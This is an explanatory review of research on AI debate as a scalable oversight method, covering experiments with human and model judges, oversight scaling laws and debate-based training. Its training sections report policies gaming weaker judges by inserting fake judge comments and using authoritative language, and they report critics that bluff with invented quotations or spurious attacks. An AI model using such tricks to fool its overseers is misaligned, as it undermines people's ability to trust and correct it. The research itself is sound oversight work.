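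The same debates gave mixed results with AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, and the smallest ones may have been unable to evaluate the arguments.

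## Experiments with weaker models as judges

In many debate experiments, a weaker language model stands in for the human judge and decides between arguments from stronger models. In the experiments below, the researchers instructed existing models to argue, without training them to win.

### Why use a model as the judge?

Experiments with model judges are cheap to run and can be much larger than human studies. The human study by Carro and colleagues used 507 responses, while *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a 2024 study from Google DeepMind, used about 5 million model outputs. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal estimated that a full debate about a programming problem cost 6 cents and took five and a half minutes with one pair of models. They could also give finished debates to a different judge, or to the same judge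 with different instructions, without the judge remembering the first reading as a person would.

Researchers usually choose questions with known answers so that they can mark every verdict right or wrong, which works only if those answers are correct. In early debates that Elasky and his co-authors ran on BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, judges endorsed 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% without a debate. The team blamed faults in the tasks, and its automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140. One task described a range of dates as including both ends, which makes ten days from 1 to 10 January, but its test expected nine. A debater who persuades a judge to accept a correct program in such a case appears to have deceived the judge.

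Results from model judges are a poor guide to how well people would judge debates. A model judge already has much of the debaters' knowledge, and it has biases of its own. The Google DeepMind team found that judges often favoured an answer because of its position, especially in debates. Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its ability would suggest, perhaps because they favour text from their own model family. The team suspects that judging debates is unfamiliar to models trained mostly to answer questions directly. It remains uncertain whether people could follow and accurately judge the arguments of a superhuman system.

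### Nine tasks, with and without hidden evidence

The Google DeepMind researchers wanted to know whether debate's success with stories hidden from the judge would carry over to other kinds of question. In three of their nine tasks, the debaters could read an article and the judge could not. In five others, which covered subjects including mathematics, logic and science, the debaters and the judge saw the same material. They also did in the last task, which combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

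Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all types of task, but consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Every judge except Gemma 7B also did better with debate than when answering alone without the article. But all the judges, even the weakest, did best when they answered alone and could read the article.

Debate lost most of its advantage when the judge could see everything the debaters could. On the five text tasks, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after a debate than alone (p = 0.037), while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B did worse with debate, probably because it was too weak to use the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, but it was judging copies of itself, so its result is little evidence of how weak judges do with strong debaters.

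The researchers read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had given the wrong verdict. Twelve were about simple logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use that information. The other 12 debates came from a set of questions about common misconceptions. In half of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had picked a reading that suited its answer.

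Judges did about as well after one round as after three. Choosing the most persuasive of four drafts for each speech made no substantial difference to accuracy. The researchers considered this a mildly bad sign for training, since such selection imitates training. Asking judges to reason step by step before ruling either made no difference or made them worse. Weak judges may have trusted their own reasoning over the debaters' better reasoning.

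### When the model chooses its answer

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also compared open consultancy, in which a model argues for the answer it chooses, with open debate, which adds an opponent that must defend the other answer. The model chose correctly on 88% of questions about an article hidden from the judge, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

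In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the model's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they accepted somewhat fewer right answers but rejected far more wrong ones. On the questions with hidden articles, judges were still more accurate overall in open consultancy, because most of the model's answers were right and judges usually agreed with them.

But the verdicts from open debate would be more useful for training, because they favoured right answers over wrong ones more strongly.

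The questions a strong model gets wrong tend to be hard, so a judge may accept its wrong answers because the question is difficult rather than because there is no opponent. This weakens the comparison, but the judges faced the same difficulty in open debate and still rejected more wrong answers.

### Stronger debaters and weaker judges

In Khan and colleagues' debates about stories, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. The Google DeepMind team found the same tendency, but much weaker. It was clearest when the judge depended on the debaters for evidence. When the judge could see the same information as the debaters, stronger debaters made little difference to the judge's accuracy, although every model the team tested argued more successfully for the right answer than for the wrong one.

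In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied the gap in ability more systematically. They had 13 models serve as both judges and debaters, using 20 questions from each of four datasets. Each model received one rating for judging and another for debating, on the scale used for chess players. The researchers compared these with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, which they used as a measure of general ability.

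More capable models were better judges on three of the four datasets, but were hardly better at defeating the judge. The same model played both debaters, so a more capable one strengthened the honest side too. Engels and colleagues consider the result promising for oversight, since a good judge might cope with very persuasive debaters. They note that this assumes the debaters really oppose each other rather than cooperate to deceive the judge.

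"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" used fitted curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the overseen model is rated 400 points above the overseer, a gap at which the stronger model would win about 91% of direct comparisons. For debate the estimate was 51.7%, and it fell further as the gap grew. A judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, so at this gap the judge would contribute almost nothing, even when the overseer can use models of intermediate ability, each checking the next. The estimates for the other three games in the study were much lower, at 9.4% to 13.5%, but random play almost never wins those games.

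The most and least capable models in the experiment were only 274 points apart, so the estimate for 400 points is an extrapolation. The general conclusion that a judge far weaker than the debaters gets little from their debate is more credible than the exact figure.

### One answer and one critic

Debate had therefore helped least where the judge could see all the information and lacked only ability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this case again in May 2026 with newer models. In their protocol, a model called the proposer writes its own answer, and a critic, played by the same model, reads it and says whether it agrees and why. Both then make further speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. Neither side has to defend a position it rejects. They compared this protocol with open consultancy.

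The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems, with hidden tests to check the programs, and 120 puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

Most of the proposers' answers were correct, so a judge who approved everything would have looked fairly accurate. The researchers therefore used a measure called macro-F1. If a judge approves a correct answers, rejects b incorrect ones and makes e mistakes, then

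macro-F1 = ½ × [2a/(2a + e) + 2b/(2b + e)]

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that approves all of them is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only ½ × (120/160 + 0) = 0.375. A perfect judge scores 1. Below, a one-point gain means a gain of 0.01.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain over consultancy (points) | Wrong answers endorsed, as a share of all verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
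| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% |

The gains on the top three pairings are statistically significant. For the larger Qwen pairing, the gain fell to 7.3 points under simpler instructions, which the researchers treat as the more reliable estimate. The bottom two results do not differ significantly from zero, but the experiment could easily have missed gains of less than 3 to 5 points.

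Where debate helped, it reduced the share of all verdicts that endorsed a wrong answer by 7 to 10 percentage points. The effect looks larger among the wrong answers alone. The Opus judge endorsed about 70% of them after a consultancy and 47% after a debate, and it approved more than 95% of the right answers in both cases. For training, this roughly doubles the gap between how often right and wrong answers earn a reward.

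Adding a second consultant was not enough to produce this effect. When the researchers gave the judge two consultants on the programming problems, each defending its own answer, the larger Qwen pairing's score did not change significantly and the smaller one's fell by 5.6 points.

### What makes a critic useful

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains the split with two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

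In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but this wasn't enough to guarantee a gain. Two pairings gained nothing, and in both, the critic was no better than the judge at checking answers, so it had no advantage to pass on.

One programming problem shows a judge making good use of a critic. The task was to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program treated only totals below n as impossible. Without a critic, the judge went through the sample inputs, which all worked, and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. For a tree of three nodes this is 5, so the program wrongly accepted 3 and 4. The judge then worked through a small case that neither debater had run, and rejected the program.

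The gpt-oss judge handled a similar warning badly. A program printed 4 for an input of zero when the right answer was 1, and the critic named this input in its last speech. The judge replied with a table in which it claimed that the program treated zero as a special case. The program contained no such code, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

To measure how often judges did their own checks, the researchers had a Claude Opus model review samples of correct verdicts. In the pairings that benefited, judges did so in at least 91% of these verdicts after a full debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% after a consultancy but only 31% after a debate, and Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 67% to 53%. The critic's presence seems to have made these two judges less likely to check. No person confirmed the Claude model's classifications, but reviewing errors alone are unlikely to explain a drop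 from 82% to 31%.

Five pairings are little evidence for a general rule, as the researchers acknowledge. Both unsuccessful pairings failed both conditions, so we can't tell from the data whether either condition matters without the other. A further test supports the idea that the critic's advantage matters. The researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger model that had played the proposer and critic, and gave it the same transcripts. After consultancy, the larger model scored 0.805 and the weaker judge 0.692, but after debate they scored almost the same (0.837 and 0.833). Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to about 3 because the stronger judge needed less help.

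Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pairing, this shorter format cost about 2 cents per problem instead of 6. The format closely resembles the written critiques that helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The researchers limit this finding to labelling answers, since rebuttals might still matter in training.

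### A critic with no reason to lie

In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal updated their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* to add three pairings on mathematics. Debate now beat consultancy in five of eight cases, including gpt-oss on mathematics. But the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a debate, 0.682 after a consultancy and 0.750 when it saw only the answer. The proposer's explanation had misled the judge, and debate only brought the score back to about where it was without the explanation. In the three pairings on code and puzzles where debate beat consultancy, it also beat judging the answer alone, by 15 to 19 points.

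A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 could favour debate by rewarding judges for a more balanced mix of approvals and rejections. The researchers responded with ordinary accuracy figures, which showed an advantage for debate of 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pairing on code. The difference remained insignificant for the two unsuccessful pairings. Debate's gain therefore doesn't result from the choice of measure, although its size depends on it.

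The commenter also argued that a debate in which the critic may agree "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning an automatic marker with an extra step, and that oversight research needs to test real opponents. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debate isn't adversarial. They chose it to make the comparison with open consultancy fair, and they plan to train models in both this version and a zero-sum one.

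The objection matters more because the judges relied heavily on the critic. In the successful pairings, their macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of this drop may be because the critic erred on harder questions, and the two models may share blind spots because they come from the same family. But the researchers concede that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, despite instructions to verify the answer itself. This is hard to reconcile with the high rates of checking in the transcripts, unless many of the checks followed the critic's lead.

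Following the critic worked because the critic was usually sincere and right. Across the five pairings, it objected to a correct answer in only 0.8% to 10.7% of debates. The proposer was right in about 60% to 74% of debates, so a critic who had to oppose every answer would object to a correct one that often, and a judge who always followed it would reject every correct answer. The open debates in the Google DeepMind study had an opponent like this. Those judges did not always follow it, but they approved fewer correct answers than judges who heard only from a consultant.

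## What happens when models are trained against the judge

A critic has little incentive to mislead the judge until it is trained to win, when a wrong verdict in its favour earns the same reward as a right one. For both debate and reward modelling, the most important question is how a model's answers change after many rounds of reward.

### Does rewarding persuasion teach deception?

Debate trains models to be convincing, and a convincing model may also be deceptive. Irving and colleagues at OpenAI raised this objection themselves in 2018, under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!", and replied that the problem is not unique to debate. Any model rewarded by a fallible judge can learn to fool the judge instead of doing the task, as models trained with RLHF seem to have done in experiments by Wen and colleagues. Debate at least rewards an opponent for exposing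 the deception.

How much debate discourages lying depends on how often opponents expose lies. Suppose two honest debaters each win half the time, and a lie wins 80% of the time if the opponent misses it but only 10% if the opponent exposes it. Lying then improves a debater's chance of winning only if opponents expose fewer than about 43% of lies. Under direct judgement there is no opponent to expose the lie, so lying always helps. But debate also rewards false accusations. An opponent who invents a flaw wins whenever the judge believes it, and the other debater can answer only if the rules allow a reply.

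Irving and colleagues also considered a more extreme danger, that a very capable system might talk a person into doing something harmful. They thought one short sentence was unlikely to be enough, so if the rules keep statements short, the system would need several, and its opponent could win by pointing out the attempt.

### Does training find honest play?

Even if honesty is the best strategy in a debate, training may not find it or keep to it. Irving and colleagues described a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and to point out lies, then forget how to point them out once there are none left. One debater then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of opponents saved from earlier stages can sometimes prevent such cycles, but it isn't guaranteed to.

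Lechner and colleagues constructed a small example in which training fails for another reason. The same yes-or-no question comes up in every round. The proposer gives an answer and one of two arguments, one good and one bad, and the responder then replies "yes" or "no". If the proposer uses the good argument, the judge rules for the true answer whatever the responder says. Otherwise, the judge adopts the responder's reply. The debaters don't know which answer is true or which argument is good.

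A sensible proposer tries one of the four combinations of answer and argument, keeps it as long as it wins, and changes it after a loss. Suppose it starts with the false answer and the bad argument. If the responder disagrees, the proposer loses and tries another combination, but if the responder agrees, the proposer wins and keeps giving the false answer forever. With a responder who always agrees, this happens at least a quarter of the time.

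A responder that only tries to limit its worst-case losses might agree. In the worst case, the proposer has the true answer and the good argument, and the responder loses every round whatever it does, so all its strategies are equally good by this standard. Lechner and colleagues recommend minimising regret instead, which counts only the losses that a better strategy could have avoided. The responder then always disagrees, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before finding the right combination. Ordinary training rewards a responder for each win, so the responder would probably also learn to disagree in this example.

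Errors by the judge can do disproportionate harm. In another of their examples, debaters who cooperate make fewer than nine mistakes on average if the judge never errs, however many questions they face. But if the judge's verdicts may be wrong in a third of rounds, no strategy is better than guessing. A quarter of the possible exchanges lead even a perfect judge to the wrong side, and the debaters can't tell which ones. The judge therefore rules for the right side only ¾ × ⅔ = ½ of the time, and the verdicts carry no information. In ordinary training, wrong labels in a third of cases would do less damage, because most labels would still be right.

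These examples are worst cases, so they can't show what usually happens in training. Guan and Hou tested prover-estimator debate by training small models, which hardly learned the game. Experiments with more capable models have produced clearer results.

### Early training runs on stories

At Anthropic in 2023, Radhakrishnan trained versions of Claude 2 to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Each debater's reward increased with how strongly the judge favoured its answer over the alternative.

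The debaters became more persuasive, and the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% on questions held back from training. A model that saw only the question and the two possible answers was right about 67% of the time. However, Radhakrishnan was also training the judge on the correct answers, and each accuracy figure combined debaters from different stages of training. The improvement therefore shows that the judge got better, but it is weak evidence about the debaters. Judges weren't clearly more accurate when both debaters were stronger.

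In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to debate before a judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts. They used a form of DPO that takes account of the judge's confidence as well as its choice. Training the debater raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although the debater's reward didn't depend on which answer was correct. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge without an opponent produced no such gain.

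Much of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from letting the judge hear both sides. When Arnesen and colleagues gave the judge arguments from two consultants, each written without access to the other's, most of the gap in accuracy disappeared. Rebuttals therefore seem to have added less than the second consultant's argument did.

In both experiments, the researchers assigned each debater an answer, so neither experiment could test whether training leads a model to choose better answers. Experiments in 2026 let the model write its own answer.

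### A critic that attacked every answer

Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen model on competition mathematics to play both a proposer, which wrote a solution, and a critic. Kenton and colleagues, who ran a similar experiment at about the same time, report that the proposer's accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge, a weaker Llama model, with spurious critiques. The critic used harsh, emotive language to attack both right and wrong solutions. In a longer version of the debate, it learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct and then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

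Solutions can improve even while the judge gets worse, as long as right solutions still earn more reward than wrong ones. Suppose a judge starts out accepting 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to attack every solution, the judge accepts only 30% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but training still rewards the proposer for being right because right solutions are accepted more often than wrong ones.

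These results came from one training run per setting, so they are better evidence that this behaviour can occur than of how often it does.

### Imitating training by selection

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated debate training without changing any model's parameters. For each question, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker Qwen model then judged how likely each solution was to be correct. The group selected the solutions that scored best to imitate training the proposer, and the most damaging critiques to imitate training the critic. Generating the text cost about $500 per question.

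The 28 questions were programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs automatically. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, the same overoptimisation seen with reward models. Adding a critic prevented this. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles, where debate also did better than letting the proposer think for longer. On the Lean proofs, the rebuttal lowered accuracy and debate did worse than longer thinking.

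Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference. This challenges debate, which relies on the critic improving along with the proposer. But the critic already had instructions to argue that every solution was wrong, and the study used so few questions that it could have missed a small benefit. A follow-up posted with the results suggests that most of the gain came from averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques.

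Selection can favour a critique that leads the judge to the right verdict through a wrong calculation. In one example, a program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a star with two arms, each one step long, the formula gives 6. One critic also arrived at 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critic said the true value was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment counts the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the true value is 5. The first move from the centre always reaches a new point. The walker then makes two-move trips through the centre, each with an even chance of reaching the other point, and needs two trips on average, so the total is 1 + 4.

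Selection is limited to outputs that a model already produces fairly often, but training can also teach the model tricks that it would almost never have tried at first and that work on every question.

### Gemini with and without an opponent

The August 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind is the most detailed comparison so far between debate and direct judgement as training methods. The researchers trained a policy model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed the same throughout training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that but soon overtook it.

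The researchers compared three ways of rewarding the policy:

1. In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether her final answer was right.
2. In debate, Bob, played by the same model, wrote a critique before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25.
3. In the third condition, a program compared Alice's answer with the answer key. This gave a rough upper limit on what the other two could achieve.

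Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed, and to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained these fake comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

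| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Accuracy later in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 74.7% | Held |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate raised peak accuracy by 2.1 points, a small gain that closed about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy held up as training continued. A developer without an answer key couldn't see when accuracy had peaked, so wouldn't know when to stop training.

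The 45% figure is rough because the researchers trained only one model with the answer key, compared with three for the baseline and four with debate. They calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, when they tend to succeed or fail together.

#### Measuring the judge

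The researchers measured reward hacking by how closely the judge's verdicts tracked the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 if every verdict is right and close to 0 if the verdicts carry no information. If the judge accepts a right answers and b wrong ones, and rejects c wrong answers and d right ones, then

coefficient = (a × c − b × d) / √[(a + b)(a + d)(c + b)(c + d)]

For example, suppose Alice writes 70 right solutions and 30 wrong ones. The judge accepts 63 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones, so Alice's average reward is 0.72 and the coefficient is 0.61. Later, her solutions are more persuasive but no more accurate, and the judge accepts 69 right ones and 24 wrong ones. Her reward rises to 0.93, while the coefficient falls to 0.33. In the baseline, reward likewise rose while the coefficient fell, but with debate the coefficient stayed stable for much longer.

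Fooling the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the data, the policy rewarded by the answer key earned much less reward on new problems than on those it had trained on, but this gap was smaller for the policy rewarded by the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, whereas a mathematical technique may help with only a few. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach a policy to fool it everywhere.

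#### What Bob learned

Bob's standard instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did, because conceding reduced his reward. Telling him instead to present the strongest case against Alice led to the same behaviour. He often persuaded the judge by pointing out steps that Alice had skipped. He also quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex, but this rarely worked.

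Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but didn't develop the other tricks seen in the baseline. The judge kept working through the mathematics step by step.

### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. Debate still kept its verdicts more accurate than no debate did. Letting Alice reply to Bob, which didn't help the standard judge, raised the weakened judge's accuracy further, to nearly what the standard judge achieved with only a critique.

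The debates were less encouraging. When Alice couldn't reply, Bob often bluffed by inventing quotations from her solution or claiming that she had misread the problem, and the weak judge was easy to sway. When Alice could reply, she wrote in capital letters and accused Bob, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give a wrong final answer, and some early solutions revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training brought her accuracy back to about its usual peak, both with and without Bob, and debate again kept the judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues think ignoring the instruction and solving the problem was an easier way to win.

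Training didn't correct Bob in the same way. When the researchers told him to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing arithmetic errors because the judge believed him. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as when Bob had his normal instructions. These are mild tests, as the researchers say, because a model can drop an instruction in its prompt more easily than a goal it has already learned.

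### Attempts that failed

Debate was one of several ideas the team tried for reducing reward hacking. Another was to show the judge two of Alice's solutions and reward whichever it preferred. This resembles the preference comparisons in RLHF, and the team hoped that seeing a correct solution would help the judge reject a wrong one. But the policy learned to exploit the judge faster than when it scored one solution at a time, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. The test was preliminary and used a model as the judge, so it doesn't show that human comparisons are easier to exploit than human scores.

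Making Alice write short, numbered steps also failed. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered with her reasoning.

Debate did no better than the baseline when the rules allowed draws, or when an existing model played Bob without further training. Kenton and colleagues conclude that Bob must be trained alongside Alice, which is hard to reconcile with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an untrained critic was enough. Selection may have been too weak to reveal an untrained critic's limits. A policy trained against the same critic for long enough might find solutions whose faults that critic always misses, as happens with a fixed judge. But the experiments with an untrained Bob were preliminary, so the disagreement is unresolved.

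#### Persuading the judge of the truth

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Bob every reason to be honest by holding Alice's solutions fixed and rewarding him according to the answer key. He became reasonably good at saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when his task was to lead the judge to the right verdict.

Bob could therefore learn to recognise errors that he had trouble getting the judge to accept. The judge may have been too slow to change its first impression, or its verdicts too inconsistent to learn from. Either problem would limit debate, because a critic who learns faster from bluffing than from explaining real errors will tend to bluff.

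### Why critiques had to be short

Kenton and colleagues obtained their main results only after limiting what Bob could write. Without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer texts. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Bob also had the advantage of going second, because he could tailor his critique to her solution, while she had to write a solution that would withstand any critique.

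The team tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and a penalty that grew with each extra word. Accuracy was similar at all three limits. At 150 words, Bob used more bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate. The limit applied only to what the judge saw, so Bob could still reason privately at length before writing.

A short critique may leave out what the judge needs. "Line 4 divides by x, but x can be 0" fits into 50 words, but an explanation of a subtle mistake in a long proof may not fit into 150. The limit could then keep out a valid objection as well as Bob's rhetoric. The right limit also depends on the judge and the task, and developers have to find it. Without an answer key, they could still notice that Bob was winning nearly every debate, but they might miss a smaller imbalance.

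Kenton and colleagues believe that debate training would probably end in judge hacking without some restriction on the players. This supports part of the objection about persuasion. In their experiment, having an opponent made Alice more honest, but only the word limit restrained that opponent.

Kenton and colleagues are less concerned about Bob's honesty, because only Alice's first answer matters after training. They compare him to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case he can whether or not his client is guilty. But the same model plays both parts, so the model that learns to write good solutions also gets practice at bluffing. The accuracy of its mathematics doesn't show whether this makes it more deceptive outside debates. The team leaves the effects of debate on deception, scheming and sycophancy to future work.

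### Why two similar experiments differed

Wells et al. and Kenton et al. each trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics against a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate in both experiments, but the judge became less reliable in Wells et al.'s experiment and stayed reliable for much longer in Kenton et al.'s.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the task. The Qwen model could solve most of its problems before training, and judging the solutions was nearly as easy as it could be. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which left it some room to improve. Kenton's team used harder problems and more capable models, so both players still had mathematics to learn. When a critic has few real errors left to find, harsh language may be the easiest way to win more debates.

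The length of the critiques probably mattered too. A limit of 768 tokens allows roughly 570 words, nearly four times the longest critique in the Google DeepMind experiment. Bob also exploited the judge when his critiques had no length limit, so the two experiments agree better than their main results suggest. Having the last word can't be the whole explanation, because Bob also had it in the main Google DeepMind experiment. The judges differed in ability as well. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

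### What debate training costs

Debate takes more computation than training on the judge's direct verdicts. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its baseline to keep the two players stable. About half of each batch of training examples went to improving Alice's solutions and the rest to Bob's critiques. Alice therefore needed more steps to reach her peak, and the models also had to generate an extra piece of text for each debate.

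Using one model for both players saves memory, but what it learns as Bob may interfere with what it learns as Alice. Separate models would avoid this but use twice the memory. Debate also makes the software more complicated and the training harder to get right. After training, debate adds no overhead, because the model can answer without Bob.

Whether debate is worth the extra resources depends on the alternatives. On problems with an answer key, checking answers against the key took fewer resources than debate and gave better results, so debate's advantage would have to come from tasks that have no answer key.

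### From mathematics to human judgement

Every judge in these training experiments was a language model, and every task had known answers. Arnesen and colleagues came closest to human judgement by fine-tuning their judge on people's verdicts, but no person judged the debates during training. People might resist capital letters and invented comments attributed to the judge better than Flash Lite did, but they might also be fooled by arguments that it would have rejected.

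Mathematics may be harder to judge than other tasks because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, not whether her reasoning was. If Bob found a real mistake in her reasoning, the answer might still be right, and the judge might have to solve the problem to find out. Mathematics is also easier in some ways, because each question has a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues expect plausible or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones when the task is subjective. The judge and policy also came from the same family of models, and people overseeing a superhuman system might make quite different mistakes from the judge's.

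Kenton and colleagues expect AI to do most of the judging in future, since a single attempt at a task can already run to millions of tokens. They expect people to design the debate rules, audit the results and revise the rules. For tasks without an answer key, they suggest training with smaller models and using the judgements of a more powerful model, kept out of training, in place of the correct answers. This would again miss errors that both judges share.
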